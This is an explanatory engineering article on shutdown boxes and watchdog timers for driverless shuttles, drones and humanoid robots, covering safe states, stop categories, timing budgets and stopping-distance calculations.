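# Safety shutdown boxes and onboard watchdogs for autonomous systems

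## What shutdown boxes and watchdogs do, and why they are kept simple

A shutdown box is a small hardware unit that can cut an autonomous machine's power or apply its brakes. It is separate from the computer that controls the machine. A watchdog is a timer that triggers an action, usually a stop, unless the computer it monitors sends a signal in time. Some older devices work in a similar way, such as the lawnmower lever that stops the blade when the operator lets go. Engineers now fit shutdown boxes and watchdogs to driverless vehicles, drones and robots, whose main computers have become too complex for anyone to check in full.

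### A shuttle whose planner freezes

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers along a campus road at 5 metres per second, about the speed of a relaxed cyclist. Its main controller (the complex computer and software that perceives, plans and drives) works out a new path ten times a second and sends speed and steering commands to the motor and brakes. Some of that software consists of neural networks, which engineers trained on examples instead of writing out the rules. Then the planning program freezes because of an ordinary fault, such as two processes each waiting for the other to finish, or the memory filling up.

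If the shuttle has no shutdown box, and nothing else aboard reacts when commands stop arriving, the motor electronics keep executing the last command they received, which was to hold 5 metres per second. The cameras and laser scanners still work, but nothing acts on their data. The shuttle keeps moving at that speed even if the road bends or someone steps out, unless a passenger presses the emergency button.

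With a box, the planning program sends a pulse to the watchdog each time it completes a cycle, and each pulse restarts a countdown of, say, 300 milliseconds. After the freeze no pulse arrives, so the countdown reaches zero and the box opens the circuit that keeps the brakes released. The shuttle rolls up to 1.5 metres during the countdown, then another 5 metres while braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. The main controller takes no part in this, and the sequence is the same whether the planner has frozen, crashed or lost its power supply.

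A shutdown box or watchdog trips when it forces the machine into its safe state, a condition the designer chooses because its risk is acceptable. For a slow shuttle, the safe state is usually standstill with the brakes on, though other machines need something else. A false trip is one that happens when the machine could have continued safely, and a missed trip is a failure to trip when the machine needed to stop. In a fail-safe design, a fault leads to the safe state. In a truck's air brakes, for example, air pressure holds back a set of springs, so if an air line splits, the springs apply the brakes. A fail-operational design, which an aircraft needs in flight, keeps the machine working after a fault, perhaps with reduced function.

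A watchdog can catch a planner that freezes, but it would miss one that keeps sending its pulses on time while steering towards a pedestrian whom the vision software has classified as a shadow. Catching that takes a fuller monitor. A monitor is any component that checks the main controller's behaviour and can override it, and a watchdog is the simplest kind. The shuttle maker 2getthere fits a fuller one, which UST Media describes as a separate and much simpler safety path that guards a fixed volume around the vehicle. As a last resort, it stops the shuttle when the predicted time to a collision falls below a limit. The path is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, and its hardware and software are certified to automotive standards, in particular ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. University groups face the same design problem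 with fewer ready-made parts. In *Managing Risk in the Design of Modular Systems for an Autonomous Shuttle*, Drage, Quirke-Brown and colleagues (2024) started from a risk assessment of an electric passenger shuttle in shared spaces and developed an architecture that combines safety features with open-source driving software.

### Why the main controller cannot carry the safety claim alone

The extra hardware would be unnecessary if the main controller were reliable enough by itself. It may become so some day, but proving its reliability has turned out to be harder than achieving it. MITRE (2021), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, judged that safe perception for automated vehicles remained "fundamentally unsolved" and that perception systems tend to fail unpredictably. It also did not accept the human driver as a backstop, which a driverless shuttle lacks anyway,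 because research has found that people make poor safety drivers when they have little to do but watch.

The most direct evidence would be a long record of safe driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that record would have to be. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

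Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and let R = 1 − F be the probability of getting through that mile without one. If the miles are independent, the probability of n clean miles in a row is Rⁿ. Now take a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers. It could still complete n clean miles by luck, and the record becomes convincing only once luck is an improbable explanation. For a confidence level C, the requirement is that Rⁿ should equal 1 − C, which gives

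n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95, the numerator is about −2.996. With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the denominator is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The result is 275 million miles without a single death. Because ln(R) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny, there is a handy shortcut: at 95% confidence, n is about 3/F. (The literature often attaches the 275 million to a rounder benchmark of one death per 100 million miles, for which the formula actually gives about 300 million.)

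A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That distance is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, one death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a ceiling, would take 8.8 billion miles.

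Jackson, Richmond and colleagues repeated this argument in *Certified Control* (2021), comparing the 275 million miles with the 20 million then claimed by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of the American car insurers, independently examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found an injury-crash rate 81% below that of human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Mileage evidence therefore works for injuries, as Kalra and Paddock's formula predicts. Injuries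 are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles are enough.

According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to separate out fatal crashes in its statistics. Even a total close to 275 million miles would not settle the question of deaths by itself, because the formula assumes that F is the same for every mile, and a change to the software can change F. Jackson and colleagues conclude that each change to the code invalidates the earlier evidence, which is a little strong for a small repair to, say, the passenger display. But a developer who wants to count old miles towards new software has to argue that the change did not affect driving behaviour. That is hard for a retrained neural network, whose behaviour may shift in situations that nobody thought to compare.

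Waymo's fleet added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic. At that rate, the company would have to freeze its software for more than sixteen months to collect 275 million miles on one version. If it froze the software for only three months and nobody died, the formula would give an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, over five times the human benchmark. Waymo instead judges each release before deployment through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and uses the mileage record as a check afterwards.

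### A part small enough to check completely

Other branches of engineering have long relied on arguments of this kind. Engineers establish that a new skyscraper will stand by analysing its structure, rather than by building many copies and counting how many collapse. For software, the nearest equivalent is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires.

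Two obstacles keep engineers from simply verifying the main controller. First, a proof needs a specification, and none exists for learned perception. As Jackson and colleagues point out, developers use machine learning to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down a compact rule for which images contain one. Second, verification takes a lot of work. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which keeps other programs from interfering with each other). Jackson and colleagues report that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and that its proof took about 200,000 lines, written by hand, and 25 to 30 person-years.

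*Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, gives figures for the proof as first completed in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the start-up code or the assembly. The figure of about 25 person-years includes design, new research and new tools, and the team thought a second attempt would take fewer than 10. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs before verification of the C code began in earnest, and the verification found another 144.

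Writing twenty lines of proof for each line of code, as seL4 required, is practical for a small program but not for a large one. At that ratio, a shutdown box with 500 lines of code would need about 10,000 lines of proof and between one and two person-years of work. A driving program with a million lines would need 20 million lines of proof and at least 2,500 person-years. These figures extrapolate linearly from a single project, and the team estimated that a second attempt would take less than half the labour. For the large program, however, the linear estimate is probably too low, because the number of possible interactions between parts of a program grows faster than the number of parts.

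The solution is to design the machine so that its safety does not depend on the large program. The trusted base of a system is the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. In encrypted messaging, for example, a message stays secret as long as the programs at the two ends encrypt and decrypt correctly, even if the network between them fails. A good shutdown box removes the shuttle's planner and its neural networks from the trusted base, at least for the claim that the shuttle will stop when a stated condition occurs.

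Aviation has an established form of this arrangement. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) compares a single-channel design, in which the complex function must meet every safety requirement itself, with one that adds a monitor. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, down to E. Designers can assign level A to the monitor and a less demanding level, such as C, to the complex function. Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted method for determining the failure rate of a learned component, and they consider the single-channel design unlikely to be acceptable for anything beyond minimal safety requirements.

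The box can serve as the trusted base only if someone shows that its check is sufficient for the safety claim and that a fault elsewhere cannot disable it. The base includes the box's code, the sensors it reads, the wiring, the relay and the brakes. Two units that look separate may still fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if the box draws its power from the main controller's supply, and losing that power does not itself apply the brakes, one blown fuse can disable both the box and the controller. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, a project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles, recommend monitors as a way to reduce how much learned components must be trusted, but they warn against assuming that failures are independent.

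### A guaranteed stop, and no guaranteed journey

Keeping the box simple makes it harder to avoid both false trips and missed ones. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a conflict between three properties. A monitor should be verifiable (small enough to prove correct or test exhaustively), tolerant (few false trips) and sensitive (few missed trips). Any two are fairly easy to achieve together. For example, a verifiable box can be made perfectly sensitive by never letting the shuttle move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening.

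Meeting all three demands at once is much harder, as falling snow shows. A simple monitor that reads a laser scanner may treat the flakes as obstacles and stop the shuttle unnecessarily. A crude filter that discards the flakes may also discard a real obstacle. A filter good enough to tell them apart may be too complicated to verify, which is the weakness the monitor was meant to cover. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a conventional monitor cannot meet all three demands on a road vehicle, and they propose a different kind. Their argument applies less to a plain watchdog, which does not interpret the surroundings, but a plain watchdog also supports a much smaller safety claim.

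Fenn and colleagues note that the monitor design also assumes that losing the function matters less than having it work wrongly. This is usually true for a shuttle moving at walking pace on a private road, but less obviously true for a drone over a crowd or the same shuttle on a level crossing.

The designer of a shutdown box can promise only that the machine will stop when a stated condition occurs, not that the shuttle will stop in a good place or that its passengers will arrive. Proof and testing can support this promise, up to the failure rates of the relays and brakes.

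## Choosing the stopped state and the time allowed to reach it

Designing a shutdown box starts with choosing the state it will leave the machine in, because the relays, timers and sensors all depend on that state. To choose it, the designer lists the hazards, names a state that ends each one, and checks that this state is safe everywhere the machine can go.

For the campus shuttle, the list of hazards might begin with hitting a pedestrian, which stopping prevents. To keep the stopped shuttle from rolling away on a slope, the brakes need to hold without electrical power. In case of a battery fire, passengers need to be able to open the doors by hand. Standing still with the brakes on and doors that open by hand is therefore a good choice for the whole route except the few metres of a level crossing, where standing still creates the hazard. The designer will find those few metres only by checking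 the route section by section.

### How the stopped state differs between machines

Six kinds of machine show how much the answer depends on what holds the machine in place once its power has gone.

| Machine | Usual stopped state | If the box only cuts power | Where the stopped state is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle | Standstill, brakes on | It coasts, unless springs apply the brakes | Level crossings, fast traffic lanes |
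| Industrial arm holding a load | Joints locked, load still gripped | Joints sag unless brakes engage; some grippers let go | Where the arm has pinned someone |
| Multirotor drone | On the ground, rotors still | It falls | Over people or roads |
| Underwater vehicle | Floating at the surface | It rises, drifts or sinks, depending on buoyancy | Under ice or in a shipping lane |
| Spacecraft | Solar panels towards the Sun, spare equipment off, awaiting commands | It loses its orientation, and then its battery charge | During a landing or a critical engine burn |
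| Walking robot | Standing in balance | It falls | Wherever a loss of balance could hit someone |

A robot arm may need separate power circuits for its motors and gripper. Spring-applied brakes can lock the joints when the motors lose power, but a vacuum gripper on the same supply would drop its load. The shutdown box should therefore cut power to the motors and keep the gripper powered. If the arm has trapped someone, the locked joints will prevent their release, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

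Designers of underwater vehicles can use an electromagnet to hold a ballast weight, so that a dead battery releases the weight and the vehicle floats up. A drone that loses power at 50 metres falls for about 3.2 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, hits the ground at 31 metres per second. A spacecraft can usually wait for instructions, except partway through a landing, but some of its electronics must survive the fault to control its orientation while it waits.

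### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Machine builders classify stops into three categories from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' manual page *Stop Categories* describes them. A category 0 stop removes power at once. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the robot to rest under control but leaves the drives powered.

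Category 0 suits a machine that comes to rest quickly by itself, or one whose brakes engage when the power goes. The shuttle's box makes this kind of stop by opening the circuit that keeps the brakes released. A Category 0 stop needs no working computer, so it is the easiest to prove. However, a heavy machine may take a long time to stop without motor braking, and Schneider Electric warns users of its drives to keep people out of the area until the axis has stopped coasting.

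Category 1 suits machines with a lot of momentum, such as a large arm at full speed, because motors can often brake them faster than friction would. The electronics that may have caused the trip still control the machine during the stop, so designers add a timer that removes power whether or not the braking has worked. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a passage in ABB's manual for its IRC5 robot controller, gives a delay of about 1 second. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches category 1 to SS1-t, a drive function that uses this kind of timer, and category 0 to safe torque off, which stops a motor from producing any turning force. Schneider Electric states that the controlled part of its category 1 stop is not safety-relevant. The safety claim then depends on removing power at the end, and the designer has to assume that the machine may not slow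 down at all before then.

Category 2 suits a pause, such as when a robot waits for someone to leave its area. Suppliers disagree about using it for anything more. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out in dangerous situations and reserves it for changes of operating mode, whereas Schneider Electric, summarising the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, lists all three categories and leaves the choice to the risk assessment. The stricter rule makes sense for a plain category 2 stop, in which nothing cuts the power if the drive starts moving again. Some drives add a certified function that detects movement after the halt, which makes category 2 easier to justify for more than a pause. For a shutdown box built because nobody fully trusts the main controller, category 0 is the natural first choice and category 1 is the usual compromise.

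### A robot that falls when it loses power

Machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, but a walking robot without power falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the fail-passive gap. A walking robot's safe state is a balanced stand, which lasts only as long as its balancing software keeps working.

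The Siemens group built a work cell around a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, to find out where certification fails. A light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it) guarded the open side of a 3 by 1.5 metre area. A certified safety controller outside the robot monitored the curtain and an emergency button, and sent its stop command by radio.

Established methods can estimate a failure rate for everything up to that command. In a conventional Siemens design that the group used for comparison, two contactors (heavy-duty relays) then remove the power, with an expected 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 79,000 years. In the humanoid, balancing software takes the place of the contactors, and nobody has established a failure rate for it. This puts the main controller back in the trusted base, even though the box was supposed to remove it.

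Ding and colleagues cut communication with the moving robot in four ways, such as switching off the radio access point, and ran three trials of each. The robot reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging but weak evidence. They are compatible at 95% confidence with a robot that falls in up to 22% of stops, by the same reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to failure-free miles. The balancing software was also working in all twelve trials, so they did not test what happens when that software fails.

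An abrupt stop may push a walking robot beyond what its balance controller can correct. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, so the designer must allow enough time for the point in the stride where stopping takes longest.

Whether a stop will succeed therefore depends on the robot's posture and motion when the command arrives. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define V(x) as the probability that a fixed stopping routine, started in state x, reaches a stable stand within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its range. The states in which V(x) is at least some threshold α form the safe-stoppable envelope. Because the group could not calculate this envelope exactly for a robot with so many joints, they simulated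 the stopping routine from many states and trained a neural network on the results to predict whether a stop would succeed. They concentrated the simulations on states that were hard for the network to classify, because a robot walking normally can stop safely from nearly all of its states and random samples would contain few failures.

If the prediction drops below α, the monitor starts the stop while it can still succeed. The dangerous error is for the network to class a state as stoppable when the robot would fall. A higher α makes this error rarer but causes more false trips. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this monitor, say it offers statistical confidence but does not by itself supply the failure-rate argument that certification needs.

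ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, at which national bodies comment on the text. The draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not homes or road vehicles. Part 2, on fitting such robots into a particular workplace, is due to follow. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries take part, and that publication is due around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

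Until then, manufacturers keep robots and people apart. Agility Robotics gave its humanoid Digit a category 1 stop, which also triggers when communication fails. The company says in *Built for the Real World* that this was still not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so every Digit in the field works behind physical barriers.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

A safe state is useful only if the machine reaches it before harm occurs. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 calls this deadline the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event, assuming no safety mechanism intervenes. In guidance for one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments compares the interval to the process safety time in IEC 61508,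 the general standard for electronic safety systems. Texas Instruments requires the chip both to detect a fault and to enter a safe state within the interval.

If the shuttle is travelling at 5 metres per second and its planner freezes with a pedestrian standing 10 metres ahead, it will reach the pedestrian in 2 seconds unless something intervenes, so the interval in this situation is 2 seconds. If the road bends 4 metres ahead and there is a wall on the outside of the bend, the interval may be under a second. The designer has to work from the shortest interval the machine could credibly face, or make sure that the short ones never arise.

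The fault tolerant time interval runs from the occurrence of a fault to the start of the hazardous event. Engineers can record when the fault occurs, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* finds that they commonly use subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) reports that ISO 26262 calls for dividing the interval among the parts of the safety mechanism but gives very little guidance on how to do it.

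For a vehicle that stops by braking, a budget in metres is often more accurate than one in seconds. The shuttle's box takes 0.3 seconds to detect the freeze and 2 seconds to brake, and the total of 2.3 seconds exceeds the 2-second interval. The pedestrian is still safe because the shuttle slows while braking and stops after 6.5 metres, so anyone comparing only the times would have rejected an adequate design.

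### A stopping distance, worked through

Consider a faster vehicle, travelling at 10 metres per second. Its watchdog has a timeout of 100 milliseconds, its relay takes 20 milliseconds to open, and its brakes need 200 milliseconds to build up force before they slow the vehicle at 4 metres per second squared. Let v be the speed, t the sum of the delays and a the deceleration. The stopping distance is

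d = v·t + v² / (2a)

The delays add up to 0.32 seconds, during which the vehicle covers 3.2 metres. Braking takes another 100/8 = 12.5 metres. The table compares this design with one with a 1-second timeout.

| Stage | 100 ms timeout | 1 s timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the watchdog | 1.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Relay delay | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Brake build-up | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Braking | 12.5 m | 12.5 m |
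| Total | 15.7 m | 24.7 m |

With the short timeout, braking accounts for 80% of the distance. Halving the timeout again would save only half a metre, while raising the deceleration to 5 metres per second squared would save 2.5 metres. With the long timeout, the wait adds nearly as much distance as the braking, and shortening the timer is the easiest improvement, as long as it doesn't cause too many false trips.

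The calculation assumes the brakes do nothing until they reach full force. If the force grows evenly over the 200 milliseconds, the true distance is about a metre shorter, which gives a small margin. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle holds a steady speed until the relay opens, which can underestimate the stopping distance. If the controller freezes while commanding an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the short-timeout design needs 16.4 metres, only 0.7 more than before. The long-timeout design needs 31.8 metres, because the vehicle speeds up for a full second and then has to brake from over 12 metres per second.

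A timed category 1 stop has a similar effect. If the box trips after 100 milliseconds, then allows 1 second of controlled braking before cutting the power, and that braking fails, the vehicle needs 25.7 metres to stop.

These distances limit the permitted speed. If the vehicle can count on a clear distance D ahead, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a·t

For D = 15.7 metres, the short-timeout design can travel at up to 10 metres per second and the long-timeout design at up to 7.3. A wet or loose surface that halves the deceleration also lowers the short-timeout design's limit to 7.3 metres per second. The designer should therefore calculate the limit for the worst surface, steepest descent and heaviest load that the operating rules allow. A watchdog does not detect what is on the road, so its stop is safe only if the vehicle was already keeping D metres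 clear when the computer froze.

People move too. The standard ISO 13855, which governs how far a light curtain must stand from a machine, sets the minimum separation as S = K·T + C. Here K is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person, T is the total time to stop the machine, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. For the humanoid cell, Ding and colleagues give these times:

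| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Safety input | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link | 30–39 ms; up to 192 ms before its watchdog trips |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms |
| Robot coming to a stand | 0.3–1.0 s |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including 39 milliseconds for the radio link. If the link takes the full 192 milliseconds that its watchdog allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. The curtain must then stand at least 2 metres from the robot instead of 1.8, before adding C, but the shorter side of the cell is only 1.5 metres. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so the group restricts its waypoints and speed. Most of the 2 metres comes from the robot's own stopping time, which they could measure but not certify.

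### When no single state is safe everywhere

If the check fails somewhere along the route and no other state does better, the simplest remedy is to restrict where the machine operates. The shuttle's operator, for example, can choose a route without the level crossing. Requiring the planner to wait until the far side is clear before entering the crossing helps with traffic queues, but not if the planner freezes on the rails. The forbidden zone must also include the stopping distance, because a shuttle that needs 6.5 metres to stop can end up on the crossing after a fault up to 6.5 metres before it. Digit's barriers apply the same principle by keeping people out of the area where the robot may fall.

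A staged stop passes through an intermediate state before the final one. A drone might descend under control over open ground and cut its motors after landing, or cut them immediately if it starts to leave its permitted area. Each stage needs a deadline, and the last stage must not depend on the part that has failed. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, proposes a limited period of degraded operation as a complement to cutting the energy. It says that no standard currently describes this function, but it sees no conflict with the existing ones. A shuttle whose planner has frozen cannot drive itself off railway tracks unless something else can steer, so the designer needs to add a backup controller, which enlarges the trusted base.

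Redesigning the machine can restore a safe state that needs no power. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes robots from Dexmate that carry their long arms on a wheeled base, with the battery and electronics placed low to keep the robot upright. Neura Robotics has kept the legs on its 80-kilogram humanoid. Its founder says that after a fault the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself instead of toppling outwards. This kind of collapse could serve as a stopped state near people if tests showed that the robot stays within a known radius when it falls from any posture, including when its joints have lost power.

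## Setting a watchdog timer

A watchdog's timeout has to be short enough that the machine can still stop within its allowed distance, and long enough that a healthy main controller always signals the timer before it runs out. The timer is a counter, ideally driven by its own clock. It counts down by one at every tick from a number the designer sets, so at 1,000 ticks a second, a starting number of 100 gives a timeout of 100 milliseconds. Each pulse from the main controller, called a refresh, resets the counter to its starting number. If the counter reaches zero, the timer's output changes state, and in a shutdown box that change starts the stop.

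The watchdog's input should respond to changes in voltage and ignore a steady level, so that a wire stuck at 5 volts does not count as a continuous refresh. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, an article in the engineering magazine In Compliance, suggests setting the timeout to the length of the longest uninterruptible task, or to the fault-tolerant time interval, plus some margin. If the vehicle still has to brake after the watchdog trips, the timeout must instead be the fault-tolerant time interval minus a margin.

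A crashed program may also refresh the timer by accident. In *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (2011), the engineer Jack Ganssle points out that crashed software seldom halts. More often the processor jumps to a random place in memory and keeps executing whatever is there. Many chips therefore accept a refresh only if the program writes two different values in turn. Ganssle notes that the pair Motorola chose for one family of chips is also a common pattern for testing memory, so a runaway memory test could keep the watchdog from timing out.

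He suggests a further guard in the program. At the start of each cycle, the program sets a variable to a known number. One routine adds a fixed amount and checks the result, and a second routine near the end of the cycle adds another amount and checks again. The program sends the refresh only if the total is right, then sets the variable to zero. If the program mistakenly jumps to the second routine without running the first, the total is wrong, so the program halts and the timer runs out.

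### Stronger kinds of watchdog

A basic timer detects only late or missing refreshes, so it misses a program stuck in a short loop that contains the refresh instruction and runs it too often. A windowed watchdog catches this fault by rejecting any refresh that comes before a lower time limit or after an upper one. It also catches a program that skips half its work and finishes early.

Some windowed watchdogs tolerate a few mistimed refreshes before they act. In Compliance describes an error counter that rises with each bad refresh and falls when the timing recovers, plus a final time limit that triggers a reset if no refresh arrives, whatever the count. This reduces false trips, but each tolerated error adds a cycle to the detection time, which the designer has to include in the timing budget.

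A windowed watchdog accepts any pulse that arrives at the right rate, whatever its source. A question-and-answer watchdog instead sends the computer a number, and the computer must perform an agreed calculation on it and return the result within the window. Some versions require four correct answers in sequence. If the designer spreads the steps of the calculation across different parts of the program, a correct answer is evidence that those parts ran in the right order. This catches skipped or misordered code and some arithmetic faults in the processor. *In Compliance* associates the method with the highest safety levels in the road-vehicle and industrial standards.

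None of these timers can detect by itself whether every program on the computer is still running. A driving computer runs many tasks (programs that take turns on the processor), and one can stop while the others continue. In a layered scheme, each task reports to a supervisor program, which refreshes the hardware timer only if all of them have reported. In Ganssle's version, every task has a counter that goes up each time the task runs. The supervisor compares each count with a minimum and a maximum, then resets the counters to zero. If it checks once a second, a task that should run every 50 milliseconds should have a count of about 20.

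Checking once a second is fast enough for a laboratory instrument but too slow for a vehicle. A task that stops late in one period may already have run often enough to pass that period's check, so the supervisor may not detect the failure for well over a second.

The supervisor can crash too, so the scheme keeps the hardware timer as a last resort. *Vivid*, a thesis on an operating system for spacecraft, describes a sequence of repairs that covers every software component and ends in a hardware watchdog. Multi-core processors can have a similar arrangement in hardware, with one timer for each core and a master timer on a separate chip. If a core's timer fails to recover the core, the master timer can cut power to the whole processor.

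### Calculating the window

Suppose a control loop is meant to run every 20 milliseconds, but it refreshes the watchdog at intervals of 17 to 26 milliseconds because other tasks sometimes delay it. The watchdog has a cheap clock, so the intervals it measures may be up to 10% longer or shorter than the designer intended.

If the clock runs slow, the window opens 10% late, and it must still be open when the earliest healthy refresh arrives at 17 milliseconds. If the clock runs fast, the window closes 10% early, and it must stay open until 26 milliseconds. With e as the clock error, the settings must satisfy

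opening ≤ shortest gap / (1 + e) = 17 / 1.1 = 15.45 ms

closing ≥ longest gap / (1 − e) = 26 / 0.9 = 28.89 ms

So the window must be set to open no later than about 15.5 milliseconds and close no earlier than about 28.9. The designer should round the first figure down, because a window set to open at exactly 15.5 milliseconds could open at 17.05 and reject a healthy refresh. The table compares a window that just fits with a tighter one and a looser one.

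| Setting | Actual opening | Actual closing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 27 ms | 14.4–17.6 ms | 24.3–29.7 ms | May reject healthy refreshes at either end |
| 15.4 to 28.9 ms | 13.9–16.9 ms | 26.0–31.8 ms | Accepts every healthy refresh; detects silence within 31.8 ms |
| 10 to 100 ms | 9–11 ms | 90–110 ms | Accepts every healthy refresh; may take 110 ms to detect silence |

Even a slightly too tight window can cause repeated false trips, because the loop sends 180,000 refreshes an hour. If one gap in a million falls outside the window, the machine makes a false trip about every five and a half hours of driving.

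With the loose window, a vehicle at 10 metres per second may travel 1.1 metres before the trip, compared with 0.32 metres for the window that fits. The loose window also misses more faults. The loop could skip three cycles, leaving an 80-millisecond gap, and then resume without causing a trip. The window that fits would trip after a single skipped cycle.

A more accurate clock allows a narrower window without causing false trips. If the clock's error is 1% instead of 10%, the limits become 16.8 and 26.3 milliseconds, and the watchdog detects silence within about 26.5 milliseconds. The designer can then narrow the window further only by making the loop more regular.

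The same settings can protect slower tasks through a supervisor. Suppose the planner should report every 100 milliseconds, and a supervisor inside the control loop withholds the refresh once more than 150 milliseconds have passed since the last report. The last refresh then comes at most 150 milliseconds after that report, and the hardware timer trips at most 31.8 milliseconds later. The box therefore starts the stop within 182 milliseconds of the planner's last report, provided the main controller's clock is accurate.

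Setting the timer depends on knowing the shortest and longest gaps between the signals that restart it. Ganssle recommends recording these gaps while the product runs its full test suite, for a day or even a week, and then adding a margin by hand. A heavier workload in service can still produce a longer gap than any seen in testing, as happened with Mars Pathfinder in 1997.

### Resetting the computer or stopping the machine

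In most electronics, a watchdog restarts the computer. Ganssle argues for resetting the processor and everything connected to it, because the hardware's state is unknown after a crash. Some timers first give the program a brief warning so it can save records or make the machine safe, but he cautions that a crashed program may be unable to do either.

A reset is enough when the machine can safely do without its computer until the restart finishes. A moving shuttle whose planner takes 30 seconds to restart cannot, so its box must stop the vehicle before the computer restarts. Restarting only part of the system takes less time. QNX's *Software watchdog* describes restarting only the failed part of the software and reserving the hardware timer for chip faults that no software restart can clear. In Compliance describes a watchdog with two outputs, one that resets a jammed sensor connection after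 50 milliseconds and one that resets the whole system after 500. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in 500 milliseconds. If designers allow a partial restart while the vehicle is moving, the countdown to the stop should keep running from the last good refresh.

Resetting worked well on the Mars Pathfinder lander, which was in no danger while its computer restarted. The computer began resetting itself a few days after the landing in July 1997. Jones (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, passed on an explanation he had heard at a conference, and Glenn Reeves, who had led the flight software team, replied with a correction eight days later. In both accounts, the underlying fault was priority inversion. A low-priority weather task held a lock that a high-priority data task needed. Several medium-priority tasks then kept the weather task from running and releasing the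 lock, so the data task had to wait.

Reeves explains that another task, which ran every 125 milliseconds to schedule the next round of communication, checked whether the data task had finished. It had not, so the software reset the computer. Jones describes this as a watchdog timer going off, but the check was a deadline in software, closer to the supervisor in a layered scheme than to a hardware timer. Reeves also corrects Jones's account of the consequences, explaining that the lander kept the data it had already collected but postponed the rest of that day's activities until the next day.

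The reset did not fix the cause, so the fault kept recurring until the team reproduced it on the ground and changed a setting so that a task holding a lock temporarily inherits the priority of the task waiting for it. The team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it then. According to Reeves, they had tested only up to the data rates they expected in the best case, and the rates on Mars were higher.

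Repeated resets can go unnoticed for a long time. Ganssle describes a product whose customers complained only that it had become slow. An unconnected input was crashing the software up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog restarted it each time. A faulty chip or a corrupted file in permanent memory can also cause endless resets, because the fault is still there after each restart.

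On a vehicle, each restart may also mean a few more metres of uncontrolled driving. If a shuttle sets off again by itself and its software crashes after five seconds, it covers up to 25 metres each time. The box should therefore count how often it trips and, after a small number of trips, keep the vehicle stopped until a person has found the cause. The count has to survive the reset. Tech Briefs describes a watchdog circuit with a register that keeps a record of what caused the last reset.

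After a watchdog trips, the system should also stay in its safe state until something outside the failed computer clears the trip. Ganssle once watched faulty hardware crash an industrial gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays. The watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter in front of the radioactive source, but the crashed program kept running and caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while a company vice-president had his head in the path of the beam.

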